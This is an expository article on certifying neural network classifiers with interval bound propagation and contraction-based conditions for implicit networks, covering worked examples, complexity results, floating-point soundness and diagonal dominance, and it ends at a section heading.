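# Certifying neural network classifiers with interval bounds and contraction conditions

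## What it means to certify a classifier's answer

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. Certifying its answer at a given input means proving that it returns the same class for every input within a stated distance of that one. Research on certification developed around neural networks because changes to the input that a person would hardly notice can change their answers. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of the least computationally demanding ways to get such a proof. It replaces every number inside the network with a lower and an upper bound and calculates with those bounds.

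### Networks, boxes and margins

A feedforward network computes its answer in layers. Write $u$ for the input, a list of numbers (for a grey image, the brightness of each pixel). Each hidden layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a list of biases and applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate. With $K$ hidden layers,

$$z_0 = u, \qquad z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_k z_{k-1} + b_k) \quad (k = 1, \dots, K), \qquad y = C z_K + c.$$

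The nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights $W_k$ and $C$ and the biases $b_k$ and $c$, which then stay fixed. The output $y$ contains one score for each class, called a logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. A network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, has ten logits.

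An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. Such inputs are easy to construct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that attackers typically use the same kind of gradient descent that trains the network, but they adjust the input instead of the weights.

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an input by the maximum norm, $\|v - u\|_\infty$, which is the largest change in any single coordinate between the original input $u$ and the altered input $v$. All inputs $v$ with $\|v - u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ form the $\varepsilon$-ball around $u$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation radius. Each coordinate can move by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction, independently of the others, so this ball is a box with lower bound $u_i - \varepsilon$ and upper bound $u_i + \varepsilon$ for each coordinate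 $i$. If brightness is scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets every pixel's brightness change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Suppose that $t$ is the correct class. The margin against another class $j$ is $m_j(v) = y_t(v) - y_j(v)$, and the answer stays correct while all margins are positive. To certify the answer at $u$ is therefore to show that

$$\min_{\|v-u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{j \ne t} \; m_j(v) > 0.$$

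Testing inputs one by one will not certify an answer. A small digit image has 784 pixels, so a box of such images has $2^{784}$ corners, and the worst input may not be at a corner.

### Sound methods and complete ones

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, state the problem as finding the sign of the smallest margin over the box. A proven positive lower bound on that margin is enough to certify the input, so a method doesn't have to compute the exact minimum. A method that certifies an input only when it has such a bound is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input that the network could misclassify somewhere in the box. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a method that never certifies anything is also sound.

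Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves that a classifier's answer is robust or finds a counterexample. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is sound, so any answer it certifies is robust, but it is incomplete, so an answer it fails to certify may also be robust.

A method can fail to certify an answer that is safe. For example, a toy network has one input $u$, two hidden nodes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, and a single margin, $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u) = 1.5 - |u|$. Within radius 1 of $u = 0$, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the answer is safe. A method that bounds each hidden node separately gives each an upper bound of 1, so its lower bound on the margin is $1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5$. It cannot certify the answer, even though no input makes both nodes equal 1 at once. At radius 0.7, its lower bound is 0.1 and it succeeds. The method can certify every radius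 below 0.75, while the answer is safe at every radius below 1.5.

Complete verifiers avoid this mistake by tracking which nodes are on. A ReLU node either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). Once a verifier has fixed that choice for every node, the remaining problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. But $n$ nodes can have up to $2^n$ combinations of choices. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended the simplex method for linear programs to postpone most of these choices. They proved properties of networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, while dedicated tools at the time could handle perhaps a single hidden layer of 10 to 20.

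### Why exact certification is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists expect that no algorithm answers them all in polynomial time. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the claim was right but the proof had two faults. The proof put no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, and a component meant to force each input close to 0 or 1 also allowed every value in between. Sälzer and Lange repaired both faults and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

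Their construction is short enough to follow. It starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and $m$ clauses; each clause lists three variables or negated variables, at least one of which must come out true. The question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange encode the formula in the function

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac12 - x_i\right) + \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) \right] - \sum_{l=1}^{m} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - s_l(x)\bigr),$$

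where $s_l(x)$ adds up the three terms of clause $l$, counting $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one. The inputs range over the box $[0,1]^n$. Each square bracket is the distance of $x_i$ from ½, so it is at most ½ and reaches that value only when $x_i$ is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum is a penalty. When all inputs are 0 or 1, it vanishes only if every clause has a true term. So $N(x)$ never exceeds $n/2$, and it reaches $n/2$ only at an assignment that satisfies the formula.

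This becomes a certification problem if the correct class has the constant logit $n/2$ and a rival class has the logit $N(x)$. The box $[0,1]^n$ is the ball of radius ½ around the point whose coordinates are all ½. At that point the network answers correctly, with a margin of $n/2$. The smallest margin over the box is positive exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast exact certifier would give a fast way to decide 3SAT.

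Certifying an answer means showing that a claim holds for every input in the box, so a single counterexample refutes it and can be checked quickly. Problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly in this way form the class coNP, the counterpart of NP, where "yes" answers have the quick check. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) places the question that complete verifiers answer among the hardest in coNP, even for ReLU networks only four nodes wide.

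*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, as one test of whether the hard cases depend on delicately chosen weights that no training run would produce. The problem remains hard, again with one hidden layer. If an exact algorithm had an expected running time polynomial in the size of the problem and in the inverse of the noise level, then efficient randomised algorithms would exist for every problem in NP.

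These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit. In practice, however, Kaulen and colleagues report that complete verifiers, despite considerable progress, often can't solve hard instances with a reasonable amount of computation.

### Surviving an attack is not a proof

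An alternative to certifying the answer is to attack the network and see whether the answer changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts from a point in the box and computes how the network's loss (a measure of its error) changes with each input coordinate. It takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. Trying several random starting points makes the attack more likely to succeed.

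Every point that PGD visits has a margin at least as large as the smallest one in the box. If the attack finds a negative margin, that point is a counterexample and rules out certification. If it finds only positive margins, the smallest of them is an upper bound on the minimum, but certification needs a lower bound. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) give an example in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, using a small network that classifies digits. PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts at radius 0.1 failed to make the network misclassify an image of an eight, but exhaustive search found a point in the same box that the network classified as a two.

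Cullen and colleagues describe a cycle in which researchers build a defence against existing attacks and a new attack then defeats it. For instance, training on adversarial examples defended against early one-step attacks, and attackers then moved on to multi-step attacks.

Evaluations of robustness therefore use two figures, both taken over a set of test inputs with known labels. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that it will continue to do so within the perturbation radius. Accuracy under attack is the share that it classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to break. The true robust accuracy lies between them:

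$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack breaks 20 of those, and a verifier certifies 55. The network's true robust accuracy is then between 55% and 70%, because the remaining 15 images were neither broken nor certified. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) aims to narrow this interval by improving the verification of each input.

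Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier. Gowal and colleagues observe that the same network's certified accuracy varies greatly with the verification method. They used an exact solver with a limit of ten minutes per image and switched to a looser method when time ran out. If that also failed to verify the image, they counted it as attackable, so their verified error rates may be too high but never too low. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a fragile network or a weak verifier.

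A certificate can show that a classifier's answer is correct only if the correct class is known. Once a network is in use, nobody supplies that class, so a certificate shows only that the answer is constant over the box, though it may be wrong.

### From interval arithmetic to contraction

Interval arithmetic began as a way to track rounding and measurement errors in numerical work, and its best-known early treatment is Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966). It was first used to train certifiable networks in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018), which borrowed from program analysis the idea of following sets of possible values through a computation, and trained networks on the resulting bounds. Plain interval bounds are often very loose on an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues then found that they could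 outperform more elaborate bounds if training adapted the network to them. Calculating the interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

A second line of work came from control theorists around Francesco Bullo in Santa Barbara and Samuel Coogan at Georgia Tech. It concerns implicit networks, whose hidden state $z$ solves the equation $z = \Phi(Az + Bu + b)$ and whose output is $Cz + c$. The map $\Phi$ applies a function such as ReLU to each coordinate. Feedforward networks are the special case in which $z$ stacks the values of all the layers. In *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021) gave a condition on $A$ under which the equation has exactly one solution. The proof rewrites the equation using a contraction, a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below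 1. Later that year, in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021) built a network of twice the size that turns bounds on the input into bounds on the output. For a feedforward network, these are the IBP bounds. In *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) studied how such bounds relate to the optimal box, the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce from the input box. Computing the optimal box is intractable in general.

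When a network is written as an equation, that equation may have more than one solution or none. For example, the equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(2z + u)$ for a single hidden coordinate has two solutions, $z = 0$ and $z = 1$, when $u = -1$, and no solution when $u = 1$. The equation for the bounds can have the same problem. This can't happen in a feedforward network, because the layer-by-layer calculation stops after the last layer and produces exactly one box.

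That box can still be loose. In the toy network above, at radius 1, the margin ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, while the bounds run from $-0.5$ to 1.5. Tightness is the width of the optimal box divided by the width of the IBP box, which here is ½. These bounds exist and are unique, but they fail to certify a safe answer. For any interval certificate, we therefore have to check separately whether the bounds exist and are unique, and how tight they are.

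## How a box of inputs is carried through the layers

Interval bound propagation starts from the box of allowed inputs and computes a new box at each step from the previous one. A feedforward network has only two kinds of step. Affine steps apply the weights and biases, and activation steps apply ReLU or a similar function. Each step has a short rule that gives the smallest possible box for that step alone. The method certifies the answer only if the last box passes a test.

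The input box can be smaller than the full $\varepsilon$-ball. Pixel brightness lies between 0 and 1, so Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, count only altered images that stay within that range. For IBP this means raising any negative lower bound to 0 and lowering any upper bound above 1 to 1. The IBP rules work for every box, including one with sides of different lengths.

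### The affine step

Suppose that the box for $z$ has lower bounds $\underline z$ and upper bounds $\overline z$. Its centre is $m = (\underline z + \overline z)/2$ and its radius is $r = (\overline z - \underline z)/2$, a list with one nonnegative number per coordinate. The affine step $a = Wz + b$ turns this box into a box with centre $m'$ and radius $r'$, where

$$m' = Wm + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

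and $|W|$ is the matrix $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The new bounds are $m' - r'$ and $m' + r'$.

This box contains every output. Any point of the old box has the form $z = m + d$ with $|d_j| \le r_j$, so coordinate $i$ of its output differs from $m'_i$ by $\sum_j W_{ij} d_j$. Each term lies between $-|W_{ij}| r_j$ and $|W_{ij}| r_j$, so the sum lies between $-r'_i$ and $r'_i$.

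The new box is the smallest one that contains all outputs of the linear map. The corner of the old box with $d_j = r_j$ wherever $W_{ij}$ is positive and $d_j = -r_j$ wherever it is negative produces exactly $m'_i + r'_i$ in coordinate $i$, and the opposite corner produces $m'_i - r'_i$. Any box that contains all outputs must include both values, and the same holds for every other coordinate. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) gives the rule in this form as the optimal bound for a linear map.

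An equivalent rule works with the lower and upper bounds directly. Let $W^+$ keep the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere, so that $W = W^+ + W^-$. Then

$$\underline a = W^+ \underline z + W^- \overline z + b, \qquad \overline a = W^+ \overline z + W^- \underline z + b.$$

The lower bound multiplies positive weights by the smallest input values and negative weights by the largest. Since $|W| = W^+ - W^-$, we have $Wm - |W|r = W^+(m - r) + W^-(m + r)$, which is the same lower bound as before. The upper bound follows in the same way. Convolutional layers, common in image classifiers, are also affine, so both rules apply to them.

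A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two hidden nodes, two logits and no biases. Its weights are

$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a ReLU between the two layers and $W_2$ in the role of the output matrix $C$. At the input $u = (1, 0.5)$ the first layer gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the logits are $(2, 1)$. The network chooses class 1, with a margin of 1.

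Now let each input coordinate change by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The first affine step keeps the centre $(1.5, 0.5)$ and gives both output coordinates a radius of $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$, so the output box is $[1.3, 1.7] \times [0.3, 0.7]$. The first output coordinate reaches 1.7 only at the input $(1.1, 0.6)$, and the second reaches 0.7 only at $(1.1, 0.4)$, so no allowed input produces $(1.7, 0.7)$. The actual outputs form a diamond with half the area of the output box.

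That box is still the smallest one for this step, because a box can't represent the fact that two coordinates depend on the same inputs. The next affine step treats every point in the box as possible, including any that no input can produce, and the resulting loss of precision can grow with depth.

### The activation step

Let $\varphi$ be an increasing function, meaning that a larger input never gives a smaller output. If a coordinate $a$ lies between $\underline a$ and $\overline a$, then $\varphi(a)$ lies between $\varphi(\underline a)$ and $\varphi(\overline a)$. No smaller interval contains every possible output, because the two endpoints produce exactly those values. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are all increasing, so applying each function to both input bounds gives its output bounds.

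ReLU leaves an interval unchanged if its lower bound is nonnegative, and maps it to the single number 0 if it contains no positive values. If an interval has values on both sides of zero, ReLU replaces the lower bound with 0 and keeps the upper bound. In the small network at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, both hidden intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves the box unchanged.

The endpoints alone are not enough to bound a function that falls and then rises. The absolute value, for example, equals 1 at both ends of $[-1, 1]$ but 0 in the middle. A valid rule must also check for a minimum or maximum inside the interval.

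A continuous increasing activation function takes every value between its values at the ends of an interval. Because it is applied to each coordinate separately, it maps a box exactly onto another box. The activation step therefore adds no unreachable points to the box it receives, so they all come from the affine steps.

Soundness for the whole network is proved layer by layer. The input box contains every allowed input, and if the box at one layer contains all values that can occur there, the rule for the next step gives a box that contains all values after that step. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) carries out this argument in Lean, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. It states soundness for each operation and extends it to a whole network by induction over the order of computation. Sound bounds can still be too loose to be useful. On 30 properties of digit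 classifiers, TorchLean's IBP code proved none, while a method with tighter linear bounds proved six.

### Two ways to test the answer

Once IBP computes a box for the last hidden layer, with centre $m$ and radius $r$, only the output layer $y = Cz + c$ remains. $C_t$ is the row of $C$ that computes the logit of the correct class $t$.

The obvious test carries the box through this layer too and compares the resulting intervals for the logits. If the lower bound of the correct logit exceeds the upper bound of every other logit, no input in the box can change the answer. For a rival class $j$, this test in effect uses the following lower bound on the margin:

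$$S_j = \underline y_t - \overline y_j = (C_t - C_j)\,m - \bigl(|C_t| + |C_j|\bigr)\,r + c_t - c_j.$$

Comparing $\underline y_t$ with $\overline y_j$ is sound but loose. The lower bound $\underline y_t$ uses the hidden values that are worst for the correct class, while the upper bound $\overline y_j$ uses those that are best for the rival. These may differ, but the network computes both logits from the same hidden values.

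The remedy is to subtract first and bound afterwards. The margin is itself an affine function of the hidden values, $(C_t - C_j)\,z + c_t - c_j$, so we can merge the subtraction into the last weight matrix and apply the affine rule once:

$$L_j = (C_t - C_j)\,m - |C_t - C_j|\,r + c_t - c_j.$$

Gowal and colleagues use this device in their version of IBP and describe it as eliding the last layer. Jafarpour and colleagues prove for implicit networks, and so for feedforward ones, that the merged test certifies every answer that separate logit boxes certify. In centre and radius form the proof takes one line. The two bounds differ only in the factor in front of $r$, so

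$$L_j - S_j = \sum_k \bigl(|C_{tk}| + |C_{jk}| - |C_{tk} - C_{jk}|\bigr)\, r_k \;\ge\; 0.$$

No term is negative, because no radius is negative and, by the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a difference is at most the sum of the absolute values. If $S_j$ is positive for every rival, then so is $L_j$.

The formula also gives the gain from merging. A hidden node's term is zero if its weights to the two logits have opposite signs or if either weight is zero. If the weights have the same sign, the term is twice the smaller absolute weight times the node's radius. Merging helps when a hidden node moves both logits in the same direction, because that shared movement cancels in the margin.

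In the small network, the rows of $W_2$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so the merged row is $(0, 2)$. The first hidden node raises both logits equally and drops out. The margin is twice the second hidden node, or $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1 - u_2)$. Three radii give three different outcomes:

| Radius $\varepsilon$ | Hidden box | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Bound from separate boxes | Margin after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
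| 0.1 | [1.3, 1.7] × [0.3, 0.7] | [1.6, 2.4] | [0.6, 1.4] | 0.2 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| 0.15 | [1.2, 1.8] × [0.2, 0.8] | [1.4, 2.6] | [0.4, 1.6] | −0.2 | [0.4, 1.6] |
| 0.25 | [1, 2] × [0, 1] | [1, 3] | [0, 2] | −1 | [0, 2] |

At 0.1 the logit intervals don't overlap, and both tests certify the answer.

At 0.15 the intervals overlap between 1.4 and 1.6, so the test on separate boxes fails. But logit 1 falls to 1.4 only if the first hidden node is at its minimum, 1.2, and logit 2 rises to 1.6 only if the same node is at its maximum, 1.8, so both can't happen at once. The merged test gives a lower bound of 0.4 on the margin, which certifies the answer.

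At radius 0.25 the merged lower bound is exactly 0, so the merged test fails. The answer is in fact unsafe at this radius, because the box contains the input $(0.75, 0.75)$, where the network gives both classes a logit of 1.5. For this network, the test on separate boxes works at every radius below 0.125, while the merged test works at every radius below 0.25, which is the full range where the answer is safe.

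The merged test is exact here because the margin depends on a single hidden node, and the bounds on one node are exact after one affine step and a ReLU. A classifier with no hidden layer is a single affine map, so its smallest margin over the ball is exactly the margin at the centre minus $\varepsilon \sum_k |C_{tk} - C_{jk}|$.

With hidden layers, the proof of the affine rule guarantees only that $L_j$ is the smallest margin over the last hidden box. That box may contain points that no input produces, and merging can't remove them. Merging doesn't help, for example, with the margin $1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, where precision is lost before the last layer.

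Certification therefore depends on the range of the margins, which are the differences between logits. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that a continuous classifier is correct throughout the input box exactly when the optimal box for these differences lies entirely on the correct side of zero. Optimal boxes for the individual logits are not always enough to show this. For example, if one logit always exceeds the other by 1 while both vary over a range of 5, their boxes overlap even though the predicted class never changes.

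### What the calculation costs

The centre and radius rule needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer, $Wm$ and $|W|r$, where an ordinary run of the network needs one. For a layer that connects 784 pixels to 100 nodes, this is 156,800 multiplications of numbers instead of 78,400. The activation steps and the conversions between the two ways of writing a box add little, so IBP takes about as much computation as two runs of the network.

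The rule with positive and negative parts takes four matrix multiplications if implemented literally, and *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) accordingly counts four network evaluations. At least half of the products are unnecessary because each weight is zero in either $W^+$ or $W^-$, but a general matrix routine computes them anyway. Gowal and colleagues therefore represent the box by its centre and radius for affine steps and by its lower and upper bounds for activations.

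The same holds for the merged test, which bounds nine margins instead of ten logits when there are ten classes. The merged matrix depends on the correct class, but a program can prepare all ten versions in advance.

Methods that carry linear expressions through the network need more computation than IBP, which carries plain numbers. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, the number of network evaluations these methods need for the same set of bounds grows with the network's dimensions. IBP's lower computation matters most during training, when a program must recompute the bounds at every step.

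### What rounding does to the guarantee

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic with real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. In single precision (32 bits per number), for example, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. Rounding in either the program that computes the bounds or the network itself can undermine a certificate.

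A known solution to the first problem is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The box may then be slightly too large, but it still contains the exact real-valued output. The verifier in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) works this way, though only on CPUs, and users can turn the safe mode off for speed. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which uses a more elaborate method than IBP, reports that safe rounding on GPUs doubles the memory, more than doubles the number of operations, and rules out the standard libraries of fast matrix routines.

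With centre and radius, a program can instead compute the centre with ordinary rounding and add a bound on the error to the radius. Rump (1999), in *Fast and Parallel Interval Arithmetic*, described an implementation that uses only standard matrix routines and proved that this arithmetic overestimates the radius of a result by a factor of at most 1.5. The overestimate arises when both factors in a product are uncertain. A trained network's weights are fixed numbers, so the affine rule has no such loss in exact arithmetic.

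George and colleagues proved in Lean that the individual operations of their single-precision interval arithmetic enclose the corresponding real values. Applying this result to a given processor requires the separate assumption that the processor follows their model of single-precision arithmetic.

Bounds on the exact output may still not contain the output the deployed network computes. A floating-point sum depends on the order of additions, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that IBP with outward rounding always encloses the exact sum, but can fail to enclose the computed sum if the additions may happen in any order.

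Szász and colleagues built a node that adds 512 ones, then a large number $\omega$, and then subtracts $\omega$. They chose $\omega$ so large that adding 1 to it has no effect after rounding. In the order given, every step is exact and IBP returns the single value 512. A machine that starts with $\omega$ rounds away each 1 and gets 0. They connected such nodes to hidden mechanisms that change a digit classifier's answers. One of their networks, triggered by numerical precision instead of the order of addition, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed both this trigger and the one based on the 512 ones, although none of the eight computing environments they tried set off the latter.

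These networks were deliberately sabotaged, but Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker who controls only the input can also exploit rounding. They darkened an image until a complete verifier could only just certify it, then searched the permitted box for an altered image with a margin close to zero. Small random changes to that image could then make rounding error change the network's answer.

The best measurements of how often floating-point error makes certificates false for ordinary networks and images concern a different kind of certificate, which bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates on three normally trained single-precision image classifiers. At the usual radii, the search found none among the certified test images. It did find false certificates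 at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every node in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this hardly changes the network, but it makes the rounding errors about a million times larger. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates.

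The same reasoning applies to IBP. Rounding can invalidate a certificate only if it changes the margin by more than the proven lower bound, so answers that pass the merged test comfortably are at little risk unless someone has designed the weights to amplify rounding. To guarantee the deployed network's answer, IBP can use the machine's precision and order of additions, if that order is fixed and known. Szász and colleagues show that its bounds then cover the computed output as well. Another option is to prove a limit on the total rounding error over the whole box and certify only when the margin's lower bound exceeds it, as Murray does for the other kind of certificate.

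## Diagonal dominance and the existence of a unique fixed point

The rules for carrying a box through a network rely on the order of its layers. An implicit network has no such order. In its equations

$$z = \Phi(Az + Bu + b), \qquad y = Cz + c,$$

the matrix $A$ may connect any node to any other, including itself. The equation for the hidden state $z$ must have exactly one solution for each input before it makes sense to bound the output. The condition on $A$ that matters most for interval bounds is a weighted form of diagonal dominance.

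### Networks defined by an equation

Suppose a feedforward network uses the same weights and receives the input $u$ in every layer, so that $z^{k+1} = \Phi(Az^k + Bu + b)$. If $z^k$ converges as $k$ grows, its limit solves the equation above. In 2019 Bai, Kolter and Koltun proposed skipping the layers and searching for the limit directly, and called the result a deep equilibrium model. Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, report that such models can match ordinary deep networks while using much less memory, because training doesn't have to store the intermediate layers. But a solution wasn't guaranteed to exist or be unique, and the search converged reliably only after careful tuning.

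*Implicit Deep Learning* (El Ghaoui, Gu et al., 2019) calls a matrix $A$ well-posed for $\Phi$ if the equation $z = \Phi(Az + s)$ has exactly one solution for every vector $s$. Here $s$ is $Bu + b$, the part of $\Phi$'s input that doesn't depend on $z$. Throughout, $\Phi$ acts on each coordinate separately, through a function whose slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent all satisfy this condition.

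With one ReLU node the equation is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(az + s)$. If $a < 1$, the graph of the right-hand side crosses the line $y = z$ exactly once for every $s$, so there is exactly one solution. If $a > 1$, there are two solutions for negative $s$ and none for positive $s$. If $a = 1$, there is no solution for positive $s$, and every nonnegative number is a solution for $s = 0$. Existence or uniqueness can therefore fail only when the feedback is positive, and a self-connection of $a = -100$ still gives exactly one solution.

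There is also an exact criterion for several ReLU nodes. The equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ means that $z \ge 0$ and $z \ge v$, with at least one equality in each coordinate. Substituting $v = Az + s$ gives a linear complementarity problem. It has exactly one solution for every $s$ if and only if $I - A$ has positive principal minors, which are the determinants of the submatrices that keep the same set of rows and columns. *Hierarchical Selective Recruitment in Linear-Threshold Brain Networks, Part I* (2018) uses this criterion for brain network models and notes that checking it is coNP-complete. Training large networks therefore requires a simpler sufficient condition, even if it excludes some well-posed matrices.

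### Banach's contraction theorem

The usual tool is a theorem about contractions that Stefan Banach published in 1922. In symbols, a contraction $T$ satisfies, for some number $\rho < 1$,

$$\|T(x) - T(x')\| \le \rho\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

By Banach's theorem, a contraction $T$ on $\mathbb{R}^n$ has exactly one fixed point, meaning a point $x$ with $T(x) = x$, and repeated application of $T$ converges to it from any starting point.

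Two fixed points $p$ and $q$ would satisfy $\|p - q\| \le \rho\|p - q\|$, which is possible only if $p = q$. To show that a fixed point exists, we apply $T$ repeatedly from any starting point. Each step is at most $\rho$ times as long as the one before, so after $k$ steps the total length of the remaining steps is at most $\rho^k/(1-\rho)$ times the length of the first step. The sequence therefore converges, and because $T$ is continuous, its limit is a fixed point. A program can use the same bound to decide when to stop iterating.

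The obvious choice for $T$ is the map $z \mapsto \Phi(Az + s)$. If no coordinate of $z$ changes by more than $t$, coordinate $i$ of $Az + s$ changes by at most $t\sum_j |A_{ij}|$, and $\Phi$ doesn't enlarge the change. So the map is a contraction in the maximum norm if every row sum of $|A|$ is below 1.

This condition is stricter than necessary for a unique solution. The equation $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2z + u)$ has a row sum of 2, yet it has exactly one solution for every input, namely $u/3$ for positive $u$ and 0 otherwise. Plain iteration can still fail to find that solution. For $u = 1$, starting from 0, it alternates between 1 and 0. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) states that a unique solution is guaranteed only if the map is a contraction. Banach's theorem proves only that contraction is sufficient, and this equation is a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary.

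### The matrix measure

The row sum treats a self-connection of $-2$ as if it were $+2$. The matrix measure keeps the sign. Choose a positive weight $\eta_i$ for each node and define the weighted maximum norm $\|x\|_\eta = \max_i |x_i|/\eta_i$, which measures each coordinate in its own unit. The matrix measure for this norm is

$$\mu_\eta(A) = \max_i \Bigl( A_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}\,|A_{ij}| \Bigr).$$

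The matrix measure of $A$ for a given norm is the rate at which $\|I + hA\|$ begins to grow as $h$ increases from zero. When $h$ is small, the diagonal entry $1 + hA_{ii}$ is positive, so taking its absolute value does not remove the sign of $A_{ii}$. The measure is at most the norm of $A$ and, unlike the norm, can be negative.

The condition $\mu_\eta(A) < 1$ is a statement about $I - A$:

$$\begin{aligned}
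\mu_\eta(A) < 1 \;&\iff\; A_{ii} + \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\eta_j}{\eta_i}|A_{ij}| < 1 && \text{for every } i\\
&\iff\; (1 - A_{ii})\,\eta_i > \sum_{j \ne i} |A_{ij}|\,\eta_j && \text{for every } i\\
&\iff\; (I - A)_{ii}\,\eta_i > \sum_{j \ne i} |(I - A)_{ij}|\,\eta_j && \text{for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

We get the second line by moving $A_{ii}$ to the other side and multiplying by $\eta_i$, and the third because the off-diagonal entries of $I - A$ are those of $-A$. A matrix is strictly diagonally dominant by rows if the absolute value of each diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. So $\mu_\eta(A) < 1$ means that multiplying each column $j$ of $I - A$ by $\eta_j$ gives a strictly diagonally dominant matrix with a positive diagonal. This property of $I - A$ is called weighted diagonal dominance.

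Diagonal dominance of $A$ itself guarantees neither the existence nor the uniqueness of a fixed point. The one-by-one matrix $A = (3)$ is diagonally dominant because its row has no other entries, but $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(3z + u)$ has two solutions, 0 and ½, when $u = -1$ and none when $u = 1$. The same example shows why the diagonal of $I - A$ must be positive, since $I - A = (-2)$ is also diagonally dominant if only absolute values are compared.

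Jafarpour and colleagues give the unweighted condition a reading in terms of neurons. If $-A_{ii}$ is the strength with which node $i$ damps itself, then the total strength of its connections from other nodes must be less than 1 plus that damping. (They call these connections outgoing, but row $i$ of $A$ holds the incoming ones.)

Solving one linear system shows whether valid weights exist. The system is $(I - M)\eta = \mathbf{1}$, where $M$ has the same diagonal as $A$ and off-diagonal entries $|A_{ij}|$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. If every coordinate of the solution is positive, the coordinates are valid weights, because every row of the second line above then holds with a gap of exactly 1. If the system has no positive solution, no valid weights exist. By the theory of M-matrices, when valid weights exist, $I - M$ has an inverse with no negative entries, so the solution must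 be positive.

### Uniqueness by averaging

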